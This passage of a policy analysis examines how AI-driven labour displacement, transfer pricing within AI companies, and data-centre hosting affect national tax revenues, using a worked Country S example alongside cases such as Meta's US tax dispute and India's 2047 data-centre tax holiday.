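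A hub has so few large taxpayers that its budget depends on a handful of companies, any of which might move its software to another country or have a bad year. Company tax is volatile even in countries with a broader range of taxpayers. The OECD reports that between 2023 and 2024, company-tax receipts fell by the equivalent of 2.2% of GDP in Norway and 1.8% in Colombia. A hub that spends its company tax on permanent commitments such as pensions may have to replace the money at short notice.

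An AI model company with large past losses would pay a hub little tax at first. Meanwhile, the hub could lose wage taxes if multinationals used AI to replace their local staff.

### Low-income importers

Low-income countries collected an average of 13% of GDP in tax in 2023, compared with 31% in high-income countries, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. The low-income countries got more than half of their revenue from taxes on goods and services. Many people in these countries work informally and pay no tax on their earnings, so the government would lose no wage tax if AI replaced their work.

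Middle-income countries also tend to rely on such taxes. RegFollower reports that in Latin America and the Caribbean, personal income tax brings in 9.6% of tax revenue and VAT brings in 28.9%.

Suppose Country S taxed the 1,500 million in wages at an average of only 10%. It would lose 150 million in wage taxes and gain 160 million in company tax, a net gain of 10 million before VAT. But residents would have 710 million less to spend, so VAT revenue would fall by about 93 million and the treasury would still lose about 83 million overall.

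This low average rate may also understate the risk. The office workers whom AI can replace are more likely than farmers or street traders to have formal jobs, where employers deduct tax from their pay. If AI replaces them, a government with few such workers could lose some of its most dependable taxpayers.

Korinek and Lockwood conclude that if AI displaces human labour, consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue. A country that relies on VAT already has a system for collecting such taxes. But VAT brings in less when residents' incomes fall, and a poor country has little room to raise the rate. Human Rights Watch, citing the IMF, counts 71 governments that collect less than 15% of GDP in tax, the level the IMF considers a tipping point for funding essential services. One of the countries it discusses is Kenya, where a 2024 bill to raise taxes on goods such as cooking oil and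 sanitary pads set off nationwide protests.

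## Transfer pricing inside AI companies

Suppose the foreign provider in the Country S example opens a local subsidiary. The subsidiary sells AI services for 1,000 million a year, spends 50 million on local staff and offices, and pays the rest of the group abroad 920 million to use the model. Its profit is 30 million, so Country S collects 6 million in company tax, compared with the 80 million that a tax on the provider's whole rent would raise.

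The 30 million is a routine return, the profit an ordinary company would expect for straightforward work such as sales and customer support. Residual profit is what the group has left after each part has received an ordinary return. The provider's costs of 600 million, which include normal returns, now consist of the subsidiary's 50 million and 30 million plus 520 million abroad. That leaves a residual profit of 400 million, the same as the rent, and all of it leaves Country S as part of the 920 million payment.

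Country S may gain more from the subsidiary's payroll than from its profit. If the subsidiary spent the whole 50 million on wages, the 30% tax on them would raise 15 million.

### Licences and cost sharing

A typical group has a parent that develops the model, a hub company that holds the right to sell it abroad, and local subsidiaries that deal with customers. The subsidiary in Country S pays the 920 million to the hub company, which must pay the parent for that right in one of two main ways.

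Under a licence, the parent owns the model and the hub company pays a royalty to use it. Under a cost-sharing agreement, the hub company pays part of the development costs as they arise and in return owns the rights to the results in its territory. It must also pay for whatever the parent built before the agreement began, known in US rules as a platform contribution.

Suppose that, of the 520 million of costs abroad, 320 million is for running the model and 200 million is for developing it. With a royalty of 500 million, the parent covers the development costs and keeps 300 million of the residual profit, while the hub company keeps 100 million. With cost sharing, the hub company pays the 200 million itself and keeps all 400 million of the residual profit, less what it owes for the platform contribution. If the group sets that payment too low, it shifts profit from the parent to the hub company.

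Country S collects 6 million in either case. The choice between a licence and cost sharing matters greatly to the home country and the hub, which is why the largest court cases are about it, but it doesn't change how much tax the customers' country collects.

### Why a model has few comparable prices

The most direct way to apply the arm's length principle is to find unrelated companies that have made the same deal. AI companies rarely sell an outsider the full right to market their best model across a region. They publish prices for using their models, but these don't establish a price for the right to sell subscriptions.

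The nearest comparison may be with Amazon and Google, which resell Anthropic's models and keep part of what customers pay. A tax authority could argue that a local subsidiary should keep a similar share. But Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with compute and own part of the company, so their resale terms may reflect those ties too.

Groups therefore often price only the subsidiary's routine work, using the transactional net margin method. They look for independent companies that do similar work and give the subsidiary a similar profit margin. The rest of the profit goes abroad, so nobody has to price the model itself.

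The result still depends on whether the margin is a share of sales or of costs. The 30 million in the example is 3% of sales. If the subsidiary instead received its costs plus 13.9%, a markup that a US court accepted for advertising sales and marketing by Facebook's Irish company, it would keep about 7 million and Country S would collect 1.4 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook’s Transfer Pricing Case Offers Lessons for Tax Teams*, Facebook also paid its Australian sales company on a cost-plus basis and defended the markup as arm's length when the Australian Taxation Office audited it.

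### Who develops the model

A group could put legal title to a model in a hub company with no engineers, but the OECD's transfer pricing guidelines limit what this achieves. Tax authorities that follow the guidelines look at which companies in the group develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit an intangible asset (the DEMPE test). For an AI model, development includes designing and training it, and enhancement includes adapting it to new uses. Staff maintain it by fixing faults, protect it by guarding against theft, and exploit it by deciding how to sell it. A hub company that provides money but makes none of the important decisions should earn only a return on its financing.

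Alvarez & Marsal's *A&M Tax Policy Quarterly Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over who should receive the return on an intangible asset. In 2020 the US Tax Court moved more than $9 billion of income from Coca-Cola's foreign affiliates to its US parent, which owned the trademarks and secret formulas. Coca-Cola has appealed. In Portugal, the tax authority challenged royalties that two local companies had paid to a Swiss company in their group. It argued that although the Swiss company owned the brands, the Portuguese companies did much of the work of developing, enhancing, maintaining, protecting and exploiting them (DEMPE). Portugal's Supreme Court agreed in September 2025 to hear an appeal in the case.

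The Portuguese argument is the one that could help a market country. A subsidiary in Country S that only sells subscriptions and answers customers' questions has no strong claim to the residual profit. Its claim is stronger if it employs engineers who adapt the model to the local language and legal system and decide for themselves how to do it. But most small markets probably have few such engineers.

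### What a share of the residual would be worth

The table compares several ways of treating the subsidiary, in millions a year.

| Treatment of the subsidiary | Payment abroad | Profit in Country S | Company tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local costs plus 13.9% | 943 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Routine return of 3% of sales | 920 | 30 | 6 |
| Routine return plus a tenth of the residual | 880 | 70 | 14 |
| Routine return plus half of the residual | 720 | 230 | 46 |
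| Routine return plus all of the residual | 520 | 430 | 86 |

Even a tenth of the residual would more than double the tax, but another country may already have taxed the same money. If Country S claims half of the residual, or 200 million, the hub should in principle reduce its own tax on that amount. If the hub refuses, the group pays tax on the 200 million twice.

India's tax authority tried to claim a share of Netflix's residual profit. Netflix India was a limited-risk distributor, so it earned a routine return while other group companies bore the main risks. As Alvarez & Marsal recount, officials pointed to its marketing, its recruitment of subscribers and the local equipment that speeds up streaming. They argued that this work made it the economic owner of valuable intangibles, and attributed 57.12% of Indian subscription revenue to it as a kind of royalty.

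A tribunal in Mumbai rejected the resulting adjustment of about $55 million. It found that Netflix India had no right to exploit the group's intellectual property and did not control the risks that determined its value. It upheld the transactional net margin method and treated the officials' allocation as arbitrary. A local company that only sells access to an AI model would be in a similar position, although courts in other countries don't have to follow the Mumbai ruling.

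The officials' percentage also shows the danger of allocating revenue instead of profit. In Country S, 57.12% of sales would be 571 million, more than the entire rent.

A subsidiary that shares in residual profit also shares in residual losses. Suppose heavy spending on training raised the provider's costs to 1,200 million, leaving the group with a residual loss of 200 million. A subsidiary that took half of that loss would turn its routine profit of 30 million into a loss of 70 million. It would pay no tax and could probably deduct the loss from later profits. A subsidiary with a guaranteed routine return would still pay 6 million in tax. When a model company is losing money, as OpenAI was in 2025, the market country may therefore collect more tax from the routine return for some years.

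A government could instead limit what subsidiaries pay abroad. Brazil used to cap the royalties that a local company could pay to a foreign company that controlled it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tried to tax the manufacturer 3M on nearly $23.7 million of extra royalties that it thought 3M's Brazilian subsidiary should have paid. According to Alvarez & Marsal, an appeals court ruled that the IRS could not attribute to 3M income that Brazilian law had prevented the company from receiving.

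If Country S capped payments abroad at 75% of sales, the subsidiary would have a profit of 200 million and pay 40 million in tax. A treaty that requires arm's length prices might rule this out. The provider could also close the subsidiary and go back to selling from abroad, in which case Country S would collect no company tax. This threat limits every attempt to tax more of the residual through a local subsidiary that the company could do without.

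### Trade through conduit countries

Hebous and colleagues looked for signs that companies route digital services through a few places. They identified the seven jurisdictions, including Ireland, where local work accounts for the smallest share of the value of information-technology exports. In some of the seven, that share is 24% to 38%, compared with 85% or more elsewhere.

In trade statistics, between 21% and 31% of digital services imports come through these seven jurisdictions. The share rose from about 21% in 2005 to nearly 29% in 2023. The pattern appears in advanced, emerging and developing economies. It is consistent with profit shifting but doesn't prove it, since a company may have ordinary business reasons to run its European sales from Dublin. The figures cover computer services in general and end in 2023, so they capture little of the recent growth in AI.

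Ordinary trade statistics also don't separate payments within a corporate group from payments by outside customers. US data do. In 2023, affiliated companies accounted for 49% of American imports of digitally deliverable services, a little less than their share of exports. Hebous and colleagues also cite a study which found that Italian firms bought about a third of their imported intellectual property and headquarters services from their parent company's country, compared with less than 10% of other services. Payments for an AI model would belong in the first category, where the buyer and seller are more often related and the price is harder to check.

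### What OpenAI's subsidiaries earn

OpenAI Ireland became the direct provider of OpenAI's services to users in the European Union on February 15, 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI’s first year doing business in Ireland*. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for 2024 say that the company acted only as an agent on customer contracts and that its parent paid it on a cost-plus basis. The profit on a ChatGPT subscription sold in Berlin therefore does not necessarily go to Dublin. OpenAI Ireland had an average of 17 employees in 2024, and its accumulated profit rose by about €406,000 during the year, to €442,000.

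The company owed €27.0 million in VAT at the end of 2024, about 61 times its accumulated profit. Under EU rules, VAT on digital services to consumers goes to the countries where the consumers live. So those countries were already collecting VAT on subscriptions, even though selling them left hardly any profit even in Ireland.

OpenAI Ireland was a routine company that year, and another part of the group evidently held the rights to the residual profit, or in practice to the losses. OpenAI has since expanded in Dublin, and plans announced in October 2026 would bring its Irish workforce to 450, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (2026). More staff would increase a cost-plus return and Ireland's wage tax revenue, but would not give Ireland a share of the residual profit.

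OpenAI's British subsidiary is larger. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports turnover of £293 million and administrative expenses of £264.1 million for 2025. The subsidiary charges its parent for the research it does, and it attributed the rise in turnover to growth in its own research, sales and marketing. It seems to be paid for its costs, not for customers' subscriptions. Turnover exceeded administrative expenses by about 11% in 2025 and 23% in 2024, so the margin isn't a fixed markup on those expenses.

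At Britain's 25% company tax rate, that £29 million difference would bring in about £7 million, before other adjustments. The 110 employees cost £258 million, including £168 million in share awards, and income tax on their pay will probably bring in several times as much as the company tax. Britain gets this revenue because OpenAI does research in London, regardless of how many people in Britain use ChatGPT.

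Anthropic and Google also sell to many foreign customers through subsidiaries. In 2025, Anthropic's standard terms named an Irish company as the seller for customers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, and the US parent for most others. Google's cloud business used an Irish company for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and a Singaporean one for much of Asia. The company named in the contract may keep almost none of the profit, as OpenAI Ireland's accounts show.

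Profitable technology groups can bring a hub much more tax. Meta's Irish unit had a corporation tax charge of €478 million in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026).

### The US case against Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, made a cost-sharing agreement with its Irish subsidiary in September 2010, when its business was worth far less than it is today. Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* explains that the Irish company agreed to pay the US company each year for technology, marketing intangibles and rights to the user community. The group thus treated its users as a valuable asset contributed by the US company, and the countries where those users lived had no part in the transaction.

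The IRS thought the Irish company had paid too little for the technology and other assets that Facebook already had. It used the income method, which compares two forecasts of the Irish company's profit: one in which it shares development costs and owns the resulting rights, and one in which it takes a licence instead. Under this method, the Irish company should pay the difference, converted into a value at the date of the agreement.

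This value is very sensitive to the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the calculation reduces future profits. An extra profit of 100 million a year forever is worth 1,000 million today at a discount rate of 10%, but only 565 million at 17.7%. Facebook used the 17.7% rate in its own transfer pricing documents, and the Tax Court adopted it in May 2025 (EY, 2025). According to Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Issues Split Ruling in Facebook*, the court accepted the IRS's method and the regulations behind it but rejected some of the IRS's most important inputs. The tax directly in dispute was only $1.73 million, but Facebook had said that the IRS's position could cost the company up to $9 billion if also applied to later years.

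Three tax scholars, Stephen Curtis, Reuven Avi-Yonah and David Chamberlain, argued that the ruling, which many commentators saw as a win for Meta, could be a Pyrrhic victory. Their article is described in TaxProf Blog's *Facebook Decision Enables IRS To Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta* (2025). They thought that because the court had upheld the regulations, the IRS could now use another part of them to raise the price of an intangible years later if the buyer's profits turn out to be unexpectedly high.

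The IRS did so within months, demanding $16 billion in tax and penalties from Meta in September 2025 for the years 2017 to 2019. Meta challenged the demand in court that December (TaxProf Blog, *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court*, 2025). Meta says the IRS wants a "do-over" in which it values the same assets by another method (Law360, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). The IRS replies that the earlier decision doesn't prevent adjustments based on what happened over the life of the agreement (Moses, *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling*, 2026).

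The two sides also disagree about which costs Meta should have shared. The IRS wants to include employees' stock options, which would add roughly $3 billion to Meta's income for 2017 and 2018, according to *Meta Must Share Option Costs Post-Altera, IRS Says* (Moses, 2026). By June 2026 Meta had asked the court to decide against the $16 billion bill without a full trial (Tax Notes International, 2026). The IRS has since defended its regulations, accusing Meta of reusing arguments that an appeals court had already rejected (Law360, *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*).

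An AI company that moved its rights abroad while still losing money would face the same problem. If its models later became very profitable, the original price would look far too low, though it might have been a fair estimate at the time. A rule that relies on hindsight protects the home country against deliberate undervaluation, but it also takes back some of the reward for a risk that paid off. In either case, the extra tax goes to the United States, not to the countries where Meta's users or the AI company's customers live.

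### US tax rules for keeping intangibles at home

American AI companies now have less reason to move their models to a hub. A law that Congress passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct 33.34% of their eligible income from foreign customers, starting in 2026. This cuts the federal tax rate on that income from the ordinary 21% to about 14%. The reduced rate was previously 13.125%, but the new law also stopped subtracting a normal return on buildings and equipment from the income that qualifies, which helps companies that own a lot of data centres.

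If the US parent earned the whole residual profit of 400 million from Country S and all of it qualified, it would pay about 56 million in federal tax instead of 84 million. A hub company taxed at 15%, the floor set by the global minimum tax, would pay 60 million. The United States also taxes the foreign profits of American groups, at 12.6% from 2026, but it credits 90% of the foreign tax, which here would cover all of the US tax. Keeping the rights in the United States would therefore save 4 million, before any state taxes.

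The 2025 law also favours American research. Companies can deduct the cost of research in the United States immediately but must spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years. A company with large past losses gets little from the 14% rate at first, because it can't use the deduction without taxable income. It may still prefer to leave its rights in the United States, where it can deduct those losses later and doesn't risk a dispute like Meta's. Country S collects the same 6 million in all these cases.

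### Pricing training data from foreign affiliates

A local subsidiary might have data to sell to its parent. *AI Training Data and Transfer Pricing* (Pastore, Osborn and Giardelli, 2026), by three tax lawyers at Mayer Brown, considers a hypothetical US company that trains a model on user data belonging to its European subsidiary. It finds that US rules don't settle whether the subsidiary is providing a service, transferring an intangible such as a trade secret, or supplying a copy of the data as if it were a physical product.

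When a parent company trains its AI model on a subsidiary's data, the tax classification of the transaction may depend on whether the parent copies the data. If the model is trained on the data on the subsidiary's own servers, the transaction looks like access to a cloud system, which US rules treat as a service. If the parent downloads a copy, it looks more like a transfer of an intangible. European privacy law may prevent the data from leaving Europe, in which case the model might have to be trained on the subsidiary's servers, with only the results of the training sent back to the parent. But training changes the model permanently, so a tax authority could argue that even this arrangement transfers something lasting.

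In theory, classifying training data as an intangible rather than a service should not change its price, because the data is worth the same either way. In practice, Pastore and colleagues expect intangibles to be valued higher and scrutinized more closely. The IRS can revise the price of an intangible with hindsight, and countries that follow the OECD guidelines may do something similar. US rules let companies provide some routine services at cost, but Pastore and colleagues doubt that most training data would qualify.

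Suppose the subsidiary in Country S spends 10 million collecting and cleaning its customers' data for the parent. If it charges only its costs, it makes no profit on the data and Country S collects no company tax on it. If the two governments agree that the data is an intangible worth 40 million, the subsidiary makes a profit of 30 million and Country S collects 6 million, as much as it gets from all the subscription sales. But the same data can train many models, and a parent that can get similar data elsewhere won't pay much for Country S's. A small country would do best with data that is hard to replace, such as records in a language that few people elsewhere speak.

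### When AI systems do the development work

DEMPE ties profit to the work and decisions of people in particular places. Anthropic and its rivals hope to use AI to build better AI, which would leave fewer people doing that work and making those decisions. *AI and tax* (Geale and Varrasso, 2026) notes that the Australian Taxation Office's guidance on intangibles requires evidence that assumes human decision-makers. It raises the same difficulty with company residence, which in Australia can depend on where directors make high-level decisions.

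Tax authorities could look for the people who set the AI's goals and approve its results. This would keep the existing test, but where a few dozen senior employees work might then determine where a lot of profit is taxed. A group could move those employees to a hub far more easily than it could move thousands of researchers.

A second approach would treat the AI's work as a service provided by the company that owns the AI. The owner of today's model would then also get credit for developing the next one, and the residual profit would stay where it already was. A third approach would assign the profit to the country where the computers run, although existing rules attribute little profit to servers alone.

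Cost-plus terms create a more immediate problem, because a subsidiary's profit is then a percentage of its costs, which are mostly staff. If AI did most of the subsidiary's work in Country S and its local costs fell from 50 million to 10 million, its profit at a 13.9% markup would fall from 7 million to 1.4 million. Company tax would fall from 1.4 million to about 0.3 million and wage taxes from 15 million to 3 million, while sales to local customers stayed at 1,000 million.

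## Data centres as a tax base

A company can transfer legal ownership of an AI model to another country by contract, but a data centre needs land, buildings and a great deal of electricity in one place, so governments can easily find and tax it. A foreign AI company that runs its own machines in a country may also have a taxable presence there, which the provider in the Country S example has so far lacked. The resulting company tax is usually small, because tax rules treat running computers as routine work and leave most of the profit with whoever developed the model.

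### When a server counts as a taxable presence

The OECD explains the terms of its model treaty in a commentary, which courts and tax authorities use when they apply treaties based on the model. The *Commentary on Article 5 Concerning the Definition of Permanent Establishment* has covered servers since 2003. Under the commentary, a server can be a permanent establishment if it stays in one place, is at the foreign company's disposal, and does more than preparatory or auxiliary work.

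Data centres easily meet the requirement that a permanent establishment stay in one place. A server that could be moved still meets it if nobody actually moves it. Countries have generally not found a permanent establishment where a business lasted less than six months. The company needs no staff at the site if the equipment runs without them, as an automatic oil pump does.

A company has a server at its disposal if it owns or leases the machine and also operates it. A company that pays an internet provider to host its website normally does not, even if it chose the server. The law firm Loyens & Loeff applies the same distinction to cloud computing. An AI company that rents capacity on machines shared with other customers has no identifiable place of its own, so it runs little risk of having a taxable presence. The risk is higher if it has dedicated servers or reserved space in someone else's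 data centre.

Whether the work is more than auxiliary depends on the business. An online shop's server does auxiliary work if it only displays a catalogue, but not if it also concludes the sale, takes the payment and delivers a digital product. By that reasoning, a server that runs an AI model does more than auxiliary work, because it does what customers pay for, while one that only stores a backup copy of the model probably does not.

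Not every country accepts this reading. HMRC, the British tax authority, holds in *INTM264700*, a page of its internal manual, that a server alone can never be a permanent establishment of a business that trades through a website, whether the business owns or rents the server. Chile and Greece did not accept all of the OECD's reading as it stood in 2014, and Portugal reserved the right not to follow it. The main changes in the OECD's November 2025 update to its model, as listed in EY's *OECD releases update to Model Tax Convention* (2025), concern matters such as remote work and natural resources, not servers.

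Countries can also disagree about what counts as controlling a server. EY's *Danish Tax Board rules Danish data center does not create a permanent* (2020) describes a group whose Danish subsidiary owned and ran a data centre for a foreign regional headquarters, its only customer. The headquarters signed contracts with Danish customers, and its engineers could install software and manage data on the servers remotely. The Danish Tax Board still found that the headquarters had no taxable presence in Denmark, because it did not control the servers as if it owned or operated them.

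A 2018 Indian ruling on MasterCard reached the opposite conclusion. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) explains that an Indian subsidiary owned and maintained the processing equipment at customers' premises. The ruling still treated the equipment as being at the disposal of MasterCard's foreign company, which controlled how it worked and used it for its core business. If an AI company runs a model remotely on a subsidiary's machines, countries could therefore differ on whether those machines are at the company's disposal.

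### Laws that require local hosting

A provider can avoid these disputes by serving a small country from machines elsewhere, unless the law prevents it. Some countries have data-localisation rules, which require companies to keep or process certain data within the country. Bowler Smith and Le (2026), in *Data Localization as Tax Nexus*, examine such rules in Vietnam, Indonesia, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. They find that a foreign AI provider can end up with a permanent establishment if it complies by setting up dedicated machines that it controls, even with no staff on site.

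Under one proposed test, a provider has a taxable presence only if the machines are in the country and the provider controls them. A provider that passes its data to an independent local host would therefore meet a data localisation rule without creating a taxable presence. The country would gain a hosting business but still could not tax the provider's profit. A provider worried about theft of its model might prefer to control the machines that hold it and accept the tax risk.

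Localisation can be an expensive way to raise company tax. Suppose a host in Country S charges the provider 115 million a year for work that would cost 95 million abroad. If the provider passes on the difference, customers pay an extra 20 million. The host's costs are 100 million, so its profit is 15 million and the government collects 3 million of company tax. This revenue would not justify the extra cost, though a government may have other good reasons for keeping data at home, such as privacy or security.

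### How much profit a host can tax

The hosting company's profit of 15 million is a 15% mark-up on its costs. The provider's rent of 400 million stays abroad. Even if the provider moved the full 320 million cost of running its model into Country S, a 15% mark-up would produce only 48 million of profit and 9.6 million of tax.

If the provider owns and operates the machines itself and so has a permanent establishment, Country S must work out what an independent company doing the same work would have earned. Bowler Smith and Le would give the local operation a routine return for hosting the model and managing its workload, and leave the residual profit with the people abroad who developed the model and prepared its data. The result could again be about 15 million.

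Country S could argue for more. Loyens & Loeff expect a server involved in the company's core business to be allocated a larger share of profit than one with a minor role. If Country S won a tenth of the residual profit, it would collect another 8 million, with the same risk of double taxation as when it claims a share through a sales subsidiary. To reduce that risk, Bowler Smith and Le recommend fixed margins that tax authorities agree to accept and better ways to settle disputes.

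The hosting profit also depends on who owns the chips. Suppose 50 million of the host's 100 million in costs is depreciation (the yearly cost of buildings and equipment wearing out), including 40 million for chips and servers. If the foreign provider owned the chips and servers instead, the host's costs would fall to 60 million, its profit to 9 million and the tax to 1.8 million. The provider would pay less mark-up, but Country S could more easily claim that the provider had machines at its disposal.

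### Taxes on property, power and water

A host country can choose from many taxes that don't depend on dividing up a group's profit. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for Vanderbilt University's policy institute, lists ten ways to tax American data centres, including taxes on property, electricity, emissions and gross receipts, and a fee for water. The table adds some of these to the Country S example, with amounts in millions a year. The host's 100 million of costs includes 30 million for electricity and 5 million for wages, and its buildings and equipment are worth 200 million.

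| Tax | Amount taxed | Rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tax on hosting profit | 15 | 20% | 3.0 |
| Tax on wages | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Electricity tax | 30 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Property tax on buildings and equipment | 200 | 1% | 2.0 |
| Water charge | – | Fixed fee | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 10.0 |

More than half of the 10 million comes from electricity, property and water. Taxes on electricity and water are simple to collect because utilities already measure each customer's use. Faivre and Cen point out that it is much harder to separate electricity used for AI from electricity used for other computing. A government that only wants revenue can avoid that problem by taxing all large data centres alike.

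The host adds these taxes to its costs and charges them to the foreign provider, plus the mark-up. If the data centre mainly serves other countries, foreigners pay most of the tax. If it serves Country S, local customers may pay some of it through higher prices. The provider may also move its computing abroad, as Faivre and Cen warn.

Few people work in a data centre once it is running. If each employee in the example earns 50,000 a year, the 5 million wage bill pays for 100 jobs. The wage tax of 1.5 million is about 0.3% of the 450 million that Country S loses when its businesses replace employees with AI. Building the data centre would bring more wage tax, but only for a few years.

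### What American states give up

American states have competed for data centres by exempting them from taxes. Ramzanali counts sales-tax exemptions and property-tax reductions among the public subsidies behind the AI boom. A hosting company can usually reclaim VAT on its servers, but US sales tax has no general refund for business purchases, so a state that exempts servers gives up revenue it would otherwise keep. At a 6% rate, exempting $40 million of server purchases a year costs the state $2.4 million a year.

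Federal tax breaks are also large. Ramzanali cites a calculation that they were worth a combined $75 billion to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in 2025. That total covers all of the companies' business, not only their data centres, and does not show how much they would have invested without the breaks.

Residents can also pay for a data centre through their electricity bills. According to Faivre and Cen, the Ohio utility AEP told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of growing demand from data centres. Part of the problem is that a utility has to build power lines and reserve supply before it knows how much electricity a data centre will use. If the data centre uses less than expected, the regulator may let the utility recover the cost from its other customers.

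Ohio's regulator requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85. Ohio and Utah have also moved to limit their incentives for data centres or attach conditions to them. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax specifically on data centres' electricity use.

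### India's tax holiday until 2047

India exempts foreign companies that use its data centres. Its Finance Act of 2026 created the exemption, which runs until March 31, 2047. An annex to the Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) reprints the conditions. The foreign company must not own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure or resources, and it must make all sales to users in India through an Indian reseller.

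At first, the government also had to approve each foreign company and each data centre. The bill removed both requirements and allowed the Indian operator to lease its data centre instead of owning it, though the government can still set further conditions by regulation. The president had approved the changes by August 18, according to The New Indian Express' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026).

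India still taxes the profits of the Indian host and the Indian reseller. If the host belongs to the same group as its foreign customer, it can use a safe harbour, a profit margin that the tax authority accepts without a detailed check. Vasudevan and colleagues give this margin as 15% of cost, the same as in the Country S example. The safe harbour does not cap the host's profit, and hosts independent of their customers negotiate their own prices.

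The host's taxable profit depends heavily on which costs the 15% applies to. Outlook Business' *India’s 2047 Data Centre Tax Break Will Draw Global Cloud Giants* describes the 15% as a mark-up on operating costs, including electricity, cooling and maintenance. If depreciation did not count, the host in Country S would apply the mark-up to 50 million instead of 100 million, and its taxable profit would halve.

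If Country S copied India's system, it would collect 3 million from the host. If the reseller earned the same 30 million as the local sales subsidiary in the earlier example, Country S would collect another 6 million from it. The total would be 9 million in company tax, and the 400 million of residual profit would still be abroad.

The exemption may cost India little, because a foreign company that only rents computing capacity would often have no taxable presence anyway. But rulings like the one on MasterCard had made companies nervous, and the exemption gives them more certainty. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor (2026), in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, warn that a foreign company with significant control over the servers could still have a permanent establishment and lose the exemption. It could also have one if its Indian reseller regularly concludes contracts on its behalf.

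It is also unclear whether the exemption covers AI subscriptions. It applies to income "by way of procuring data centre services", which fits a cloud company that rents Indian capacity and resells it. Vasudevan and colleagues doubt that it automatically covers all the subscription income of a business that uses the data centre only in the background. An AI subscription might fall into either category, since the customer pays for both the computing and the model.

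It is too early to know how much investment the holiday will attract. In February 2026, before Parliament enacted the holiday, Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) reported that nearly $70 billion of data-centre investment was already under way in India and another $90 billion had been announced. At least some of that money would probably have come without the holiday. The exemption requires no minimum investment. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had argued against setting a minimum, according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026).

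### Uzbekistan and discounted power

Uzbekistan offers AI and data-centre investors tax exemptions and cheaper electricity, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report* (2026). Electricity discounts can cost a government more than tax exemptions, because the government may end up paying the data centre to come.

Suppose Country S gave its data centre a 20% discount on the 30 million a year it spends on power, a saving of 6 million. If Country S also exempted the data centre from company, electricity and property taxes, it would collect only 2 million a year from wages and water, leaving it 4 million worse off than if the data centre had never been built. The discount would cost Country S less if the power would otherwise have gone to waste, and more if another customer would have paid above the normal price.

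### Why countries undercut each other

Suppose a provider plans to build one data centre, either in Country S or in a neighbouring country that suits it equally well. Each government can charge the usual 10 million a year in taxes or reduce the total to 6 million. If both charge the same, each has an even chance of winning the data centre. The table shows each country's average revenue in millions a year.

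| | Neighbour charges 10 | Neighbour charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Country S charges 10 | Country S 5, neighbour 5 | Country S 0, neighbour 6 |
| Country S charges 6 | Country S 6, neighbour 0 | Country S 3, neighbour 3 |

Country S raises more by charging 6 million, whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour is in the same position, so both cut their taxes and expect 3 million each, although they could have had 5 million each if neither had cut them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

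The bidding could continue below 6 million. If the data centre costs its host 2 million a year in roads and other public services, either government could keep cutting until it charged only 2 million and gained nothing. A government that also hopes for jobs or prestige might charge even less. The World Bank warns of such a race to the bottom, in which the public takes on much of the financial risk while companies keep much of the return.

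Regions within a country also compete. India Briefing's *Gujarat Launches Data Center Policy 2026-2029 to Attract Hyperscale Investments* (2026) reports that the Indian state of Gujarat is offering 20-year incentives on top of the national exemption. Country S and its neighbour would both benefit from agreeing to keep taxes at 10 million, but either would gain by breaking the agreement, and the provider might find a third country. The global minimum tax makes company tax holidays less valuable to large groups, though it lets them deduct part of the value of their buildings and machines.

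Companies have a reason to ask for long tax guarantees. They can choose between countries before construction, but they can't move the building and power lines afterwards, so the government could then raise their taxes. A promise that lasts until 2047 reduces that risk, but it also stops the government from raising the tax if the site later becomes valuable. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so even without a guarantee a company can leave gradually by putting its next generation of chips in another country.

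### When scarce power gives the host a rent

A host country can charge higher taxes than its neighbour if it has an advantage the neighbour lacks. Suppose cheap hydroelectric power in Country S saves the provider 8 million a year compared with the neighbour's site. If the neighbour has cut its taxes to 2 million, Country S can charge almost 10 million and still win the data centre. The 8 million is economic rent from the river, much like the oil in Shaviro's comparison, and the provider can't earn it elsewhere.

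The government doesn't automatically receive this rent. If it sells the power at a discount, the provider gets the rent. If a private company owns the dam or the only suitable land, it can take the rent by raising its price. To collect the rent, the government could auction the right to connect to the grid, charge the full market price for public power, or tax the land. In an auction, bidders would reveal how much the site was worth to them, so officials wouldn't have to guess.

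For now, a site with power already available may be worth more than one that will be ready in three years, as the high price of Anthropic's short-term compute suggests. This advantage would shrink as other countries built power stations and data centres, so a host country might do better to charge for it at the start than to rely on a tax many years later.

A small economy may not have enough electricity to build a tax base from data centres. A US executive order described by the Press Information Bureau defines a large data-centre project as one that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. One such project could use much of a small country's spare supply and raise electricity prices, so the government would have to weigh the extra tax revenue against higher bills for households and local businesses.

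Public opposition can also make sites scarce. Ramzanali cites American polls that show opposition to building more data centres, and Faivre and Cen cite accounts of interrupted water supplies in communities that already have data centres. If many communities refuse new ones, the places that still accept them can charge more.

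## The global minimum tax

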